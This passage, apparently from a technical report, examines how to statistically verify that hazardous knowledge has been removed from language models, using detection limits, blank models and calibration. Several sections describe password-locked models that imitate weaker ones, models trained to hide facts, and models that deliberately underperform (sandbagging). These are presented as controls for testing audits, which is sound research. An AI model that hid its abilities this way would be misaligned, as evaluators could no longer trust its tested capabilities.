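"Not significantly above chance" means only that a score is below the limit of blank, which is easier to achieve on a smaller test. On a test with 20 questions, a tester who accepts a false-positive rate of at most 5% would need at least nine right answers to report remaining knowledge. A model that knows a fifth of the answers would score below nine about 60% of the time.

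A claim of removal needs the opposite burden of proof. The tester first chooses a tolerated level, say 5% of the questions, and then has to show that the model knows less than that. Statisticians call this equivalence testing. The full version checks for a difference in both directions, but for dangerous knowledge the upper side matters most. The tester calculates an upper confidence bound, which is the highest share of the answers the model could know that is still reasonably compatible with its score, and accepts the claim only if this bound is below the tolerated level.

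For a score of 26% on 1,273 questions, the standard error (the standard deviation expected from chance alone) is 1.23 points. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the expected score is 26 + 1.645 × 1.23, or 28.0%, which corresponds to a share known of 4.0%. The result supports "less than 5% remains" but not "less than 2% remains". A score of 26% on 157 questions would also be "at chance", but the upper bound on the share known would be 9%.

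Testers can use the detection limit to work out in advance which tolerated levels are realistic. Even a model with no knowledge will sometimes guess more answers correctly than expected, so on a test with 1,273 questions, the tolerated level must be about 5.4% for such a model to have a 95% chance of passing. A developer who promised to show that less than 1% of the capability remained would usually fail with this test, even if the removal had been perfect.

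Some audits fall between the two approaches. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) used a membership inference attack that scores 0.5 at chance, and accepted any score between 0.45 and 0.55. They say this range is an engineering tolerance, not an equivalence test, and that three training runs per setting were too few to show equivalence. The fixed range is better than a bare significance test because they chose it before the main experiments. But it doesn't account for the uncertainty in the score, so a noisy result can fall inside it by luck.

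Other audits can show only that unlearning failed. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes a procedure in which an auditor trains and unlearns a model many times, choosing at random which batches of data go into the forget set, and then tries to work out the choice from the unlearned model. If the auditor is right more often than chance allows, the excess gives a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, the gap between unlearned and retrained models. A high lower bound proves that the method is bad, but a lower bound of zero can't support a claim of removal, because the gap could still be any size.

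### Correlated questions

The formulas treat each question as a separate piece of evidence. Test questions often come in groups, for instance several about the same virus or drawn from the same paper, and a model that knows one answer in a group is likely to know the others. Ten such questions then provide less information than ten unrelated ones. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a correction from survey research called the design effect:

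$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(\bar{n}-1),$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the average size of a group and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers within it. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

No measured correlation for WMDP is available here, so this example assumes one. If the 1,273 biology questions fell into groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the design effect would be 2.8. The test would be equivalent to about 455 independent questions, and its detection limit would rise from 5.5% to 9.2%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that on real tests, standard errors that allow for grouping can be more than three times as large as those that ignore it. If the standard error here were three times as large, the 1,273 questions would be equivalent to about 141 independent ones, and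 the limit would rise to 17%.

These examples assume that the correlation is as strong in blanks as in models with a little knowledge. If a blank guessed at random, its answers would be uncorrelated and its limit of blank would stay at 27.0%. Real models without the knowledge may not guess at random, since they can apply the same rule of thumb to every question in a group.

*Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in an audit of models that recognise the same person in pictures from different cameras. The task was to unlearn the people who had asked for deletion. Chen and colleagues calculated uncertainty by person rather than by picture, because pictures of one person resemble each other. The uncertainty in their attack score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection, was ±0.022 with 376 people in the request, ±0.046 with 50 and ±0.153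 with five. Even with five people, the attack easily detected a model that had kept all of the data, but it could miss a smaller leak. Chen and colleagues write that a result at chance for such a small request "is not evidence of anything".

### A small but critical part

An average score can hide the knowledge that matters most. Suppose 30 of the 1,273 biology questions concern one difficult step in making a weapon, and an unlearned model still answers all 30 correctly but guesses on the rest. Its expected score is 26.8%, and it would pass as a blank about 58% of the time. A tester who scored those 30 questions separately would find all of them answered correctly, which guessing would almost never produce.

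Testers should therefore choose critical groups of questions in advance and report each group's score separately. Each group will be small, so its detection limit will be high, and the test will detect only fairly complete knowledge of the material it covers. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If each of 40 groups has a 5% false-positive rate, about two will look suspicious by chance. Testers can reduce this number with a standard correction for multiple comparisons, which makes the threshold for each group stricter.

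Chen and colleagues come close to measuring a detection limit for an unlearning check, although for image models and not language models. They trained models to keep some of the 676 people they were supposed to forget, then tested whether audits could detect this. Membership attacks and an average over all 676 people both detected the violation when the model had kept 34 people (5%), but missed it at 14 (2%). All 14 were among the top 15 when the people were ranked by how confidently the model recognised each one compared with clean models.

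This is the empirical method that Armbruster and Pry recommend, with a small known amount deliberately left in the sample. It is not a full limit of detection because it does not give the probability of catching each violation across many independently trained models. The ranking also needed five clean models for comparison, which would be expensive for a large language model. Still, it shows that the same check can miss 2% or find it almost perfectly, depending on whether the auditor averages the results.

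Averages over several training runs cause a similar problem. Gulati and Wunder found a setting of one unlearning method that, averaged over three runs, met their thresholds for both selective forgetting and keeping the model useful. But only one of the three models met both thresholds, and none passed the membership test. A developer releases a single model, so that model has to pass the check.

### Should results with uncertainties replace detection limits?

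Some scientists think detection limits do more harm than good. Blaauw (2016), in *Detection limits should be a thing of the past in gamma-ray spectrometry*, argues that reporting a result as "not detected" discards information. Researchers in this field identify chemical elements from the radiation that a sample gives off. Blaauw thinks they should always assume an element is present, use the measurement only to determine how much there is, and report every result with its uncertainty, even when the estimate is negative.

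Blaauw tested this on 91 plastic capsules. No single measurement of scandium was precise enough to count as a detection, and a third of the results were below zero. But the average of all the measurements was 1.9 ± 0.6 picograms, which is above zero with 99.9% confidence. Leaving out the negative results would have raised the average to 3.1 picograms.

The argument also applies well to unlearning. A score of 26% on 1,273 questions is more informative as "1.3% known, ± 1.6%" than as "at chance". If 20 models treated with the same method each scored 26%, each would pass on its own, but their combined score would be almost four standard deviations above 25%, provided their lucky guesses were independent. Blaauw also objects to reporting the detection limit as an upper limit on what a particular sample contains. The upper bound should come from the result itself, which is why it was 4.0% for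 the Llama model and not 5.5%.

But a detection limit, unlike a single result, describes the test before anyone uses it, so a developer or regulator can judge whether the test is worth running. Blaauw accepts the need for such a figure and would keep the limit of quantitation, or state the expected uncertainty at several levels. Deciding whether to release a model also requires a threshold, even if the measurement does not. The best practice is to state the detection limit before the test, and the estimate with its upper bound afterwards.

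Blaauw's proposal also relies on uncertainties that physicists can calculate with confidence, because they know the expected position and shape of each element's signal. The ± 1.6% for a language model covers only random variation from guessing. If a model that never learned any dangerous biology would score 30% by ruling out implausible options, then a score of 26% is below the blank, and the estimate of 1.3% means very little.

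## What a model without the knowledge scores

A model that picks options at random scores about 25% on WMDP biology. Few models guess at random, even in a subject they know nothing about, because the wording of the options often reveals the answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Under the formula (S − 25)/75, a program that used only option length would appear to know 28% of the answers.

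The right blank is a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge but otherwise has the same abilities as the model under test. Its score can't be calculated from the number of answer options, so it has to be measured. Calculations below that name no source are this report's own.

### Questions that give away their answers

O'Brien and colleagues showed three large models the options for each WMDP biology question but left out the question. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3 scored highest even though its training data reportedly ended in December 2023, before WMDP came out, so memorisation probably doesn't explain its score. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) found the same weakness in other tests. In 11 of 12 cases, models that saw only the options did significantly better than they would have by always giving the most common answer,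 and larger models tended to do better than smaller ones.

All three models got 405 of the 1,273 questions right without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues dropped these and called the remaining 868 the robust subset. They also built a second subset for a format called cloze. The tester attaches each option to the question separately, records the probability the model assigns to it (adjusted for length), and counts the most probable option as the model's answer. The options never appear together, so the model can't compare them. This subset has 1,076 questions because it leaves out those that don't work in this format, such as questions with "all of the above" as an option.

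O'Brien and colleagues tested a model trained on ordinary data and two versions trained on filtered data, one with a weak filter and one with a strong filter that removed more documents.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 dropped | Robust subset (868) | Cloze subset (1,076) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
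| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

On the full test, a model that had seen almost none of the material scored about 40%. A tester who took 25% as the blank would conclude that it had the knowledge to answer a fifth of the questions. The choice of blank also changes the estimate for the unfiltered model, from 37% of the questions with a blank of 25% to 21% with a blank of 39.9%.

The filtered models still beat guessing by nine or ten points on the robust subset. Some questions there can probably still be answered through shortcuts, since O'Brien and colleagues dropped a question only if all three models answered it correctly from the answer options alone. A model can also rule out some options with ordinary biology. The advantage disappears in the cloze format, which suggests that most of it came from comparing options.

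On the 405 dropped questions, the strongly filtered model scored 24 points below the unfiltered model, compared with 8.5 points below on the robust subset. The two models would have scored about the same on the dropped questions if those required no knowledge of the subject. A model that knows the field can recognise a true statement among the options without seeing the question, so a "shortcut" question may still measure knowledge. The cloze subset looks like the better choice for detection, because its blank is close to 25% and the gap between the two models is still 12 points. But it is harder (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 72% on the full set and 46% on the cloze subset), so it may miss knowledge that a model can recognise but not produce.

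### Candidates for a blank

Testers have at least five candidates, and the better ones generally cost more.

| Blank | What it accounts for | Main weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | The number of options | Ignores all clues and general knowledge | None |
| The same model, shown only the options | Clues in the options | Treats some real knowledge as clues | One more run of the test |
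| A model older than the facts | Clues and general reasoning | Is usually less able, and works only for new facts | New questions |
| A model retrained without the forget set | Whatever the other data teach | May learn the same facts elsewhere | A full training run |
| A data-filtered model | Whatever can be learned outside the topic | Depends on the filter's mistakes | A filter and a full training run |

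The options-only test takes so little compute that every unlearning paper could report its result. The tester should run it on the original model, because a method such as RMU disrupts the model's processing of hazardous terms wherever they appear, including in the answer options.

Li and colleagues suggested writing future questions from papers published after a model's training data ended, since the model cannot have memorised them. Such questions give a baseline for new findings, but they cannot test whether older hazardous knowledge remains, and a model may predict some new results from earlier work in its training data. Deeb and Roger's test avoids the second problem by using random birth years for made-up people, which a model can only guess until it is trained on them.

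Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who built the unlearning benchmark BLUR, call comparison with a retrained model the "gold standard". But they note that, besides the expense, the tester may not have the original training data, and that tracing a behaviour to particular documents is hard. Cosma and Finke (2026) could retrain models for *RULER* because they mostly studied small networks. They recommend the comparison for occasional audits, but not for individual deletion requests or the largest models.

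A model retrained without the forget documents is the wrong blank if those documents don't contain the knowledge being tested. *SHRED* (2026) tested whether the forget documents supplied with WMDP contain the answers to its questions. For each question, it searched those documents for any word of at least seven letters from the correct answer. It found one for 92.9% of the biology questions, though many matches were coincidences, and for only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. A model retrained without those documents would therefore score above 25%, and would be a fair blank only for a claim about the documents, not about the capability.

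Testing a model that never had the knowledge can also show that a pass mark is wrong. Cosma and Finke used a membership attack and accepted scores between 0.45 and 0.55, the same range as Gulati and Wunder. On a set of German credit records, models retrained without the forgotten records, of which there were only ten, averaged 0.70. These models would have failed even though they had never seen those records.

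### How the filtered models were made

O'Brien and colleagues' models are the closest thing to a true blank for WMDP biology. All have the same design and 6.9 billion parameters, and each was trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages, and the last 50 billion came from a mixture with more scientific papers and instructions. The filtered models trained on a little of their remaining text more than once, so that their training lasted as long as the unfiltered model's.

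O'Brien and colleagues made the keyword list by having a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers in the WMDP biology forget set. They kept 6,178 terms that were relevant and not too common in general biology. The strong filter dropped every document with two or more of these terms, which was 8.4% of the web pages and 9.4% of the final mixture. The weak filter treated the web pages the same way, but in the final mixture an automatic classifier reviewed the flagged documents and could restore them. The weak filter dropped 5.0% of that mixture.

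General ability hardly changed. The unfiltered model scored 44.9% on MMLU, the weakly filtered one 44.8% and the strongly filtered one 43.2%. O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filter had made the model bad at multiple choice by removing too many exam-style documents. They gave the unfiltered and weakly filtered models extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, screened with the same keyword list. Both gained about two points on the robust subset, so the gap remained.

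The filter makes two kinds of mistake, one that raises the blank and one that lowers it. In tests on labelled documents, the keyword list caught 98% of the relevant ones and missed 2%. When O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier to remove only documents it judged more likely relevant than not, it removed 0.94% of the 410 million web documents. If roughly that share is truly relevant, the keyword list would have missed about 80,000 relevant documents. The real number could be higher, because the labelled documents were mostly scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and a forum post that explains the same thing in plain words may contain none of the listed terms. Any knowledge the model gained from the missed documents would make the blank too high.

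The other mistake is to remove harmless text. Only 44% to 58% of the documents that the keyword list flagged were relevant, depending on the test set. The strongly filtered model therefore also missed some ordinary biology, which would make the blank too low for a model that is supposed to keep that knowledge.

A tester can check the blank itself for leftover knowledge, but the same detection limit applies. With 1,076 cloze questions and a guessing rate of 25%, the limit of blank is 27.2%. Both filtered models score below this, so the test detects no leftover knowledge in either. However, it would reliably detect knowledge only in a model that knew about 6% of the answers or more.

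Training one of these models took about five days on 128 high-end graphics processors, and a $476,000 computing contract covered all the project's pretraining runs. That is cheap compared with training a frontier model. O'Brien and colleagues released the models, so anyone can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered one and compare the result with its filtered counterparts, which few other models have.

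### The same ability and the same procedure

A good blank for one model may be a poor one for another. The filtered models' 40% on the full test is a guide for models of similar ability, but a stronger model would probably score higher without any hazardous knowledge, because it is better at reasoning from ordinary biology and exploiting clues. If the blank is too weak, its score will be too low, and the tester will mistake general ability for leftover knowledge. The tester may miss real leftover knowledge if the blank is too strong.

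Weak models can also score low because they can't use the answer format. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their random starting weights. The models averaged 25.9% on the usual version of MMLU, which requires a letter as the answer. This is barely above guessing. They averaged 37.5% when scored instead by the probability they assigned to the text of each answer. The models had learned some of the material but could not yet connect it to the letters A to D. Using them as a letter-format blank for a more developed model would therefore set the blank too low.

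The blank must also go through everything the tested model does, including any extra training. Deeb and Roger tried their relearning procedure, which trains on some facts and tests on others, on a model that had never seen any of the random birthdays. Its highest score was 31.2%. By the guessing formula, that score would mean the model knew 8% of the birth years, which Deeb and Roger had made up.

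Much of this excess may come from picking the best result. The standard procedure tries six learning rates, tests the model after each of six passes through the training data, and reports the highest score. Each score is an average over two sets of 157 questions. If the control went through the same steps, its result is the highest of 36 scores. With random guessing on 314 questions, the highest of 36 independent scores would average about 30%. Successive scores from one training run are not independent, so the expected maximum is somewhat lower. A treated model that reached 31% in the same way would give no evidence of hidden knowledge, although 31% on a single planned test would look suspicious.

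A blank can also learn something from the training examples that helps it answer other questions. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned TOFU, a popular dataset about 200 fictitious authors, into 2,000 multiple-choice questions. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before the dataset existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, even though facts about one invented author should not help with questions about another. Feng and colleagues conclude that the dataset contains patterns that carry over from one author to the next. Without this control, a tester would have taken the same rise in an unlearned model as proof that it still held knowledge about the fictitious authors.

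Even training on false information can raise a score. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the WMDP forget papers to be full of errors, then trained filtered models on the result, hoping to make the hazardous knowledge harder to learn. The models' scores often went up. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit clues in the questions.

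### How much blanks differ from one another

Two models that both lack the knowledge will not score the same. Part of the difference is luck in guessing, which shrinks as the test gets longer. The rest comes from the models themselves, since one may rely more on long options or have learned more ordinary biology, and more questions do not reduce it. If the blanks average $b$ on a test of $n$ questions, and $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of the differences that guessing does not explain, the limit of blank becomes

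$$\text{LoB} = b + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{b(1-b)}{n} + \sigma_b^2}.$$

The detection limit changes in the same way. In the table, $b$ stays at 25% so that the results are comparable with the earlier ones, and models with a little knowledge are assumed to vary as much as blanks do.

| Standard deviation between blanks | Detectable share, 1,273 questions | Detectable share, unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|
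| 0 points | 5.5% | 0% |
| 0.5 points | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| 1 point | 7.0% | 4.4% |
| 2 points | 10.4% | 8.8% |

With a standard deviation of 2 points, a test ten times as long as WMDP biology would lower the detectable share only from 10.4% to 9.0%. A developer in that position would gain little from writing more questions and should spend the money on understanding the blanks instead.

No published measurement of this spread for WMDP was found, but related figures suggest that 2 points is too high for close siblings. The final scores of Madaan and colleagues' ten models had a standard deviation of 0.49 points on MMLU. Guessing on its 14,042 questions would produce a standard deviation of 0.37 points, and subtracting the variances leaves about 0.3 points for real differences between the models. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) trained three copies of a smaller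 model on different data for the last tenth of training, and found standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.9 points, depending on the test. O'Brien and colleagues tried four combinations of filters, and the resulting models scored between 34.0% and 36.8% on the robust subset, a range narrow enough that luck alone could explain it.

Scores differ more between less closely related models. The scores of the three large models that saw only the options had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, or about 1.9 after allowing for chance. These models are not blanks, and three are too few for a good estimate, but their spread shows that a standard deviation of 2 points is realistic if a tester has to use other developers' models as blanks.

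A tester with only a few blanks cannot estimate their spread well. The usual statistical correction replaces the multiplier 1.645 with 2.3 for five blanks, 3.4 for three and 7.7 for two. A tester with a single blank cannot estimate the spread at all and has to use an estimate from elsewhere.

Cosma and Finke's main measure compares how a treated network and a retrained network respond internally to the forgotten records. It should be zero if the two networks match as well on those records as on the kept ones. To test the measure on blanks, they retrained ten networks for each of ten datasets and applied it to every pair. The values centred on zero, as they should. But the measure works only if the original and retrained networks start from the same random weights and process all the data at once. When Cosma and Finke trained in small random batches, as developers of large models do, the result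 changed sign for three of the four unlearning methods. The differences they were looking for were so small that ordinary randomness in training could hide them.

### Scores below the blank

Suppose a model that never learned the material would score 40%, which is the blank. A score of 25%, which unlearning papers often treat as ideal, is then a sign that something other than removing the knowledge has happened. For a blank of 39.9% on 1,273 questions, only 5% of results should fall below 37.6% by chance. Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% after RMU and Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 26% after representation rerouting, both below that threshold. The Llama model's MMLU score was 61% after treatment, well above the filtered models' 43% to 45%, so its blank is probably higher than 40%.

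This changes how to read the Llama result, because the detection limit of 5.5% assumed that a model answers correctly when its weights contain the answer and otherwise does as well as a blank. A model that scores far below a blank is failing questions that a blank would get right from clues and ordinary biology, and it may also be failing questions whose answers are in its weights. Its score therefore puts no useful upper limit on the knowledge they contain.

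A low score can have more than one cause. A model that always answers "A" will score about 25% regardless of its knowledge, which the tester can detect by counting the letters. The treatment may also have removed ordinary biology knowledge along with the hazardous part. A tester can distinguish missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge by giving the model a passage that contains the answer. O'Brien and colleagues did this with 1,000 questions based on abstracts from the forget set. The filtered models could use the abstracts, but models treated with representation rerouting, which O'Brien and colleagues call circuit breaking, still tended to answer incorrectly. The rerouted models had also scored lower than the filtered models on the robust subset. Missing knowledge cannot explain a failure to use an answer that is in the prompt, so the method must be interfering with how the model handles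 the topic. This is suppression rather than removal, though it can be a useful safeguard.

Cosma and Finke saw something similar inside image models. One of their measures ranks how close each forgotten picture is to its nearest kept picture, and should average 0.50 if the forgotten pictures blend in with the rest. In ResNet-18, it was about 0.50 before unlearning and fell to between 0.03 and 0.16 after a method that combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. Cosma and Finke interpret this as pushing the pictures further away than correct retraining would. Choosing the unlearning method with the lowest score favours such overshooting, so developers should aim for the blank's score.

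A match with the blank does not prove removal either, because leftover knowledge can raise the score by as much as suppression lowers it. Suppose a developer takes the unfiltered model, which scores 52.8%, and applies a method that removes no knowledge but makes the model guess on 46% of the questions. The model's expected score would be 39.9%, the same as the strongly filtered model's.

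## Calibration curves and floor effects

To estimate how much leftover knowledge a model could have at a given score, a tester needs to know how the test responds to known amounts of knowledge. Laboratories calibrate their own tests by measuring samples with known amounts of a substance and plotting the readings against those amounts. The resulting plot is called a calibration curve. As before, calculations below without a cited source are this report's own.

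### A dilution series

Doctors can treat some liver diseases by infusing donor cells, and later need to know how many remain in the patient's liver. Lombard, Fabre and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Human Microchimerism following Allogeneic Cell Transplantation Using Droplet Digital PCR*, describe a test that measures the amount of a gene the donor has and the patient lacks, relative to a reference gene that both have.

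To calibrate the test, Lombard and colleagues mixed DNA with and without the donor's gene in known proportions. They started at 100% and diluted fourfold at each step, down to 0.0061%, and added a blank at 0%. They measured each mixture 24 times for each of six genes. The limits of detection were between 0.010% and 0.018%, but the limits of quantitation were much higher, at 0.098% for two genes and 0.39% for the other four. In one patient's biopsy, two genes gave readings of 0.026% and 0.033%. Donor cells were therefore present, but the researchers could not reliably state how many.

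The series also showed an error that R², the usual measure of fit, does not detect. For one gene, the readings fell almost exactly on a straight line (R² was 0.9998, where 1 is a perfect fit), but they were 20% to 30% too low over most of the range. Pure donor DNA gave a reading of 69%, and the 25% mixture gave 18%. A laboratory can correct for this error once it knows about it.

The formula used so far for question tests, $S = g + (1-g)\,r$, is also a calibration curve, but it assumes that the score rises linearly with knowledge. Checking this would require models with known amounts of the target knowledge.

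### Models trained on known amounts

The closest equivalent of a dilution series would be to train the same model several times, keeping 0, 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100% of the documents on the dangerous topic each time. The tester would then run the removal check on every model to find the check's limit of detection. For hazardous knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models come close to the two ends of the series, but no published work appears to fill in the steps between them. Three training runs at each of the six levels would take about 276,000 processor-hours at the scale of their models.

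Researchers have built calibration curves from models trained on harmless material. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to remove Spanish from a small model by confining it to certain weights during training and then deleting those weights. To estimate how much Spanish remained, they trained ordinary models on the same English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and plotted a calibration curve from each model's loss on Spanish text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as the model learns the language.

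Shilov and colleagues then tested a model whose training had included 144 million Spanish tokens that were not labelled as Spanish. After they deleted weights to remove its Spanish, its loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or about 0.13% of all the Spanish text. This is the closest published equivalent to reading residual capability off a calibration curve. The figure may be too low, because deleting weights can make Spanish words so improbable that the loss understates what the model still knows. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other main experiments but not in this one.

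*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) used larger models, with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into their training data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The number of documents alone does not define a dose, because the same number of copies were memorized less well when the rest of the training data was larger. Timing also mattered. Text that appeared only in the first quarter of training left no measurable memory in the finished model, while text that appeared only in the last quarter left more than text spread throughout. A tester who saved money by adding the target documents at the end of training would therefore get too strong a response to each dose.

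The effect of a dose also depends on how many documents repeat the same fact. If a tester keeps a random 1% of the documents, a fact that appeared in 50 of the originals has a 39% chance of remaining in at least one, and a fact that appeared in five has a 5% chance. If the tester keeps 10%, the chances are more than 99% and 41%. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that the share of passages a model could reproduce rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, which is a good reason to space the doses by multiples.

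A simpler design uses only models with all of the knowledge or none of it. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, took 30 models trained on facts about fictitious authors and 30 trained without those facts, and compared 12 measures of remaining knowledge. They rated each measure by the probability that a model with the knowledge gets a higher reading than a model without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best measure reached 0.95. ROUGE, which scores an answer by the words it shares with the correct one, reached only 0.79, so it would rank a model with none of the knowledge above a model with all of it about a fifth of the time. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) applied the same check to 20 measures, and *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extended it to models that also handle images. None of these comparisons shows how a measure would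 respond when 5% of the knowledge remains.

Researchers have saved many checkpoints at increasing strengths of unlearning, but nobody knows how much knowledge each one contains, so they can't serve as a dilution series, which needs known amounts. The strength setting only controls how strongly the method pushes the model to forget. When Deeb and Roger varied the strength of RMU over a wide range, retraining still brought back much of the forgotten material at the strongest settings, even though the model's score on material it was supposed to keep had fallen to 25%.

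### Hidden knowledge as a positive control

Laboratories also run positive controls, which are samples known to contain the substance. If a test misses its positive control, a negative result on another sample means little. The equivalent for an unlearning check is a model that contains knowledge researchers have hidden.

Deeb and Roger made a model that hid knowledge instead of losing it. They taught it random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. Then they froze that half and applied unlearning to the second half, so the layers that had learned the birthdays did not change. They also trained the model to keep other random birthdays, to push it towards hiding each targeted birthday separately. Its score fell to 35% on the targeted birthdays and was 82% on the others. After they retrained it on some of the hidden birthdays,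 it scored 83% on the rest.

According to the guessing formula, the model knew 97% of the answers at first, then appeared to know 13% after the hiding and 77% after the retraining. The ordinary question test therefore detected about 14% of the knowledge in the weights, and the test after retraining detected about 79%. Few other experiments allow this comparison, because the true amount of knowledge is usually unknown. But the hiding took many attempts and a long search for settings, and Deeb and Roger say it is unclear how far the result applies to knowledge hidden in more natural ways.

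Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, hid skills instead of facts. They trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. A tester can try to bring out the skill without the password, and the score with the password shows how much skill was hidden.

For programming and mathematics, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden skill. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no examples because it rewards the model for correct answers. It worked only if the locked model already got some answers right. A model that imitated a very weak mathematician produced too few correct solutions to reward, so reinforcement learning recovered much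 less of its skill, even though the skill was fully intact.

These controls may be too easy. The models only had to learn a simple rule about a password. Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained them to be good at the hidden tasks, which may have made the skills easier to bring out. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes a similar point about later work, which tested methods on models that weren't built to resist them.

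There are also too few controls to estimate how often a check succeeds. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately perform below their ability, acknowledges that its ten models were not enough to estimate detection rates. Even if a check caught ten out of ten sandbagging models, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it catches at least 74% of them. To conclude with the same confidence that it catches at least 95%, it would have to catch 59 out of 59.

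### Do planted and natural knowledge respond alike?

A control is useful only if it behaves like the samples it stands in for, a property laboratory scientists call commutability. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025) explain in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration* that the same amount of a substance should produce the same response in a reference material as in a routine sample. A material may be commutable for one pair of measurement methods but not for another.

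Artificial controls often differ from real samples in ways that matter. Laboratories that look for tumour DNA in blood sometimes use controls made by breaking up DNA mechanically, which produces a different pattern of fragments from the one in a patient's blood. According to *Harmonising ctDNA Measurement in Haematological Malignancies*, such controls can distort the limits of blank and detection and make a test look better than it is.

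Planted facts may also be easier to remove than facts a model learned in its original training. With two of the three unlearning methods that Deeb and Roger tested, retraining recovered most of the facts from original training but few of the planted birthdays. They suspect that the short training used to plant facts changes the model only superficially. Small flaws in the planted material can also affect the result. An early version of their dataset accidentally gave a few names two different birthdays, and retraining recovered the birthdays in that version. After they replaced the duplicates, retraining could no longer recover most of the birthdays unlearned with those two methods.

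The amount of knowledge that remains at a given question score also depends on how often a fact appeared in training. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models on 10,000 made-up biographies, repeating some ten times as often as others. They then made the models unlearn the answers to questions about either the common or the rare biographies. In a typical case, scores on the questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when they gave the model the beginning of a biography and let it continue, it scored about 20 points higher on the common ones. They found a similar effect for real facts, such as capital cities, in a model with 7 billion parameters.

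Planted facts are usually rare, while basic virology appears in many textbooks and papers. A tester who calibrated a check on rare planted facts would probably underestimate how much common knowledge a model had kept.

The wording of planted facts can also limit their usefulness. Wei and colleagues inserted some test questions into the training data in multiple-choice form, then tested the model with fill-in-the-blank versions. Its accuracy fell as the number of inserted copies rose. In another experiment, they trained models of different sizes on many paraphrases of each biography. At high numbers of copies, the larger model answered questions from a person's name alone better than a model trained on exact repeats. Planted facts should therefore appear in many wordings, as natural facts do.

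Testers with access to the training data could check commutability directly. They would pick harmless natural facts, count how often each one appears, and plant invented facts at the same frequencies and in equally varied wordings. They would then apply the same unlearning method to both kinds of fact and score them on two different tests. If the relationship between the two tests' scores is the same for both kinds, the planted facts are a reasonable substitute for natural ones on those tests.

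### Floor effects

Calibration may show that a test gives the same score over a whole range of abilities. A floor effect occurs when a score stays at its lowest value while the underlying ability still varies. This is a different problem from noise. If scores scatter with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the average score rises by $m$ for each unit of knowledge, the limit of detection is roughly

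$$x_D \approx \frac{3.29\,\sigma}{m}.$$

More questions make $\sigma$ smaller, but on a floor $m$ is close to zero, and no practical number of questions can make up for that.

Multiple-choice tests can have a floor because the tester records only the model's most probable option. Suppose a treated model gives the right option a probability of 30% on every question and one wrong option 40%. It scores zero, and it would still score zero if the right option had only 5%. Adding more such questions would not distinguish the two cases.

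Wei and colleagues found a floor of this kind in their planted texts. For Wikipedia passages, one of their larger models showed a clear difference in loss after four copies, but a difference in exact recall only after 16. Between four and 16 copies, a tester who asked the model to recite passages would find nothing, however many passages they tried.

Loss has no such floor in their results, although it is very noisy at low doses. In their largest model, a biography inserted once had a lower loss than one never inserted only 54% of the time. This rose to 65% after four copies and 90% after 16. Because even one copy lowers the average loss, testing more biographies can make up for the noise. If the losses follow normal distributions with equal spreads, a tester could reliably detect a single copy by comparing the average loss on about 1,200 inserted biographies with the average on 1,200 others.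 Four copies would take about 70 of each, and 16 copies about seven.

Long tasks have a practical floor even when the score never quite reaches zero. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and each step succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Success per step | Success at the whole task | Chance of no success in 20 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
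|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.02% | 7 |
| 80% | 11% | 10% | 27 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 56% | 105 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 89% | 494 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 98% | 3,067 |

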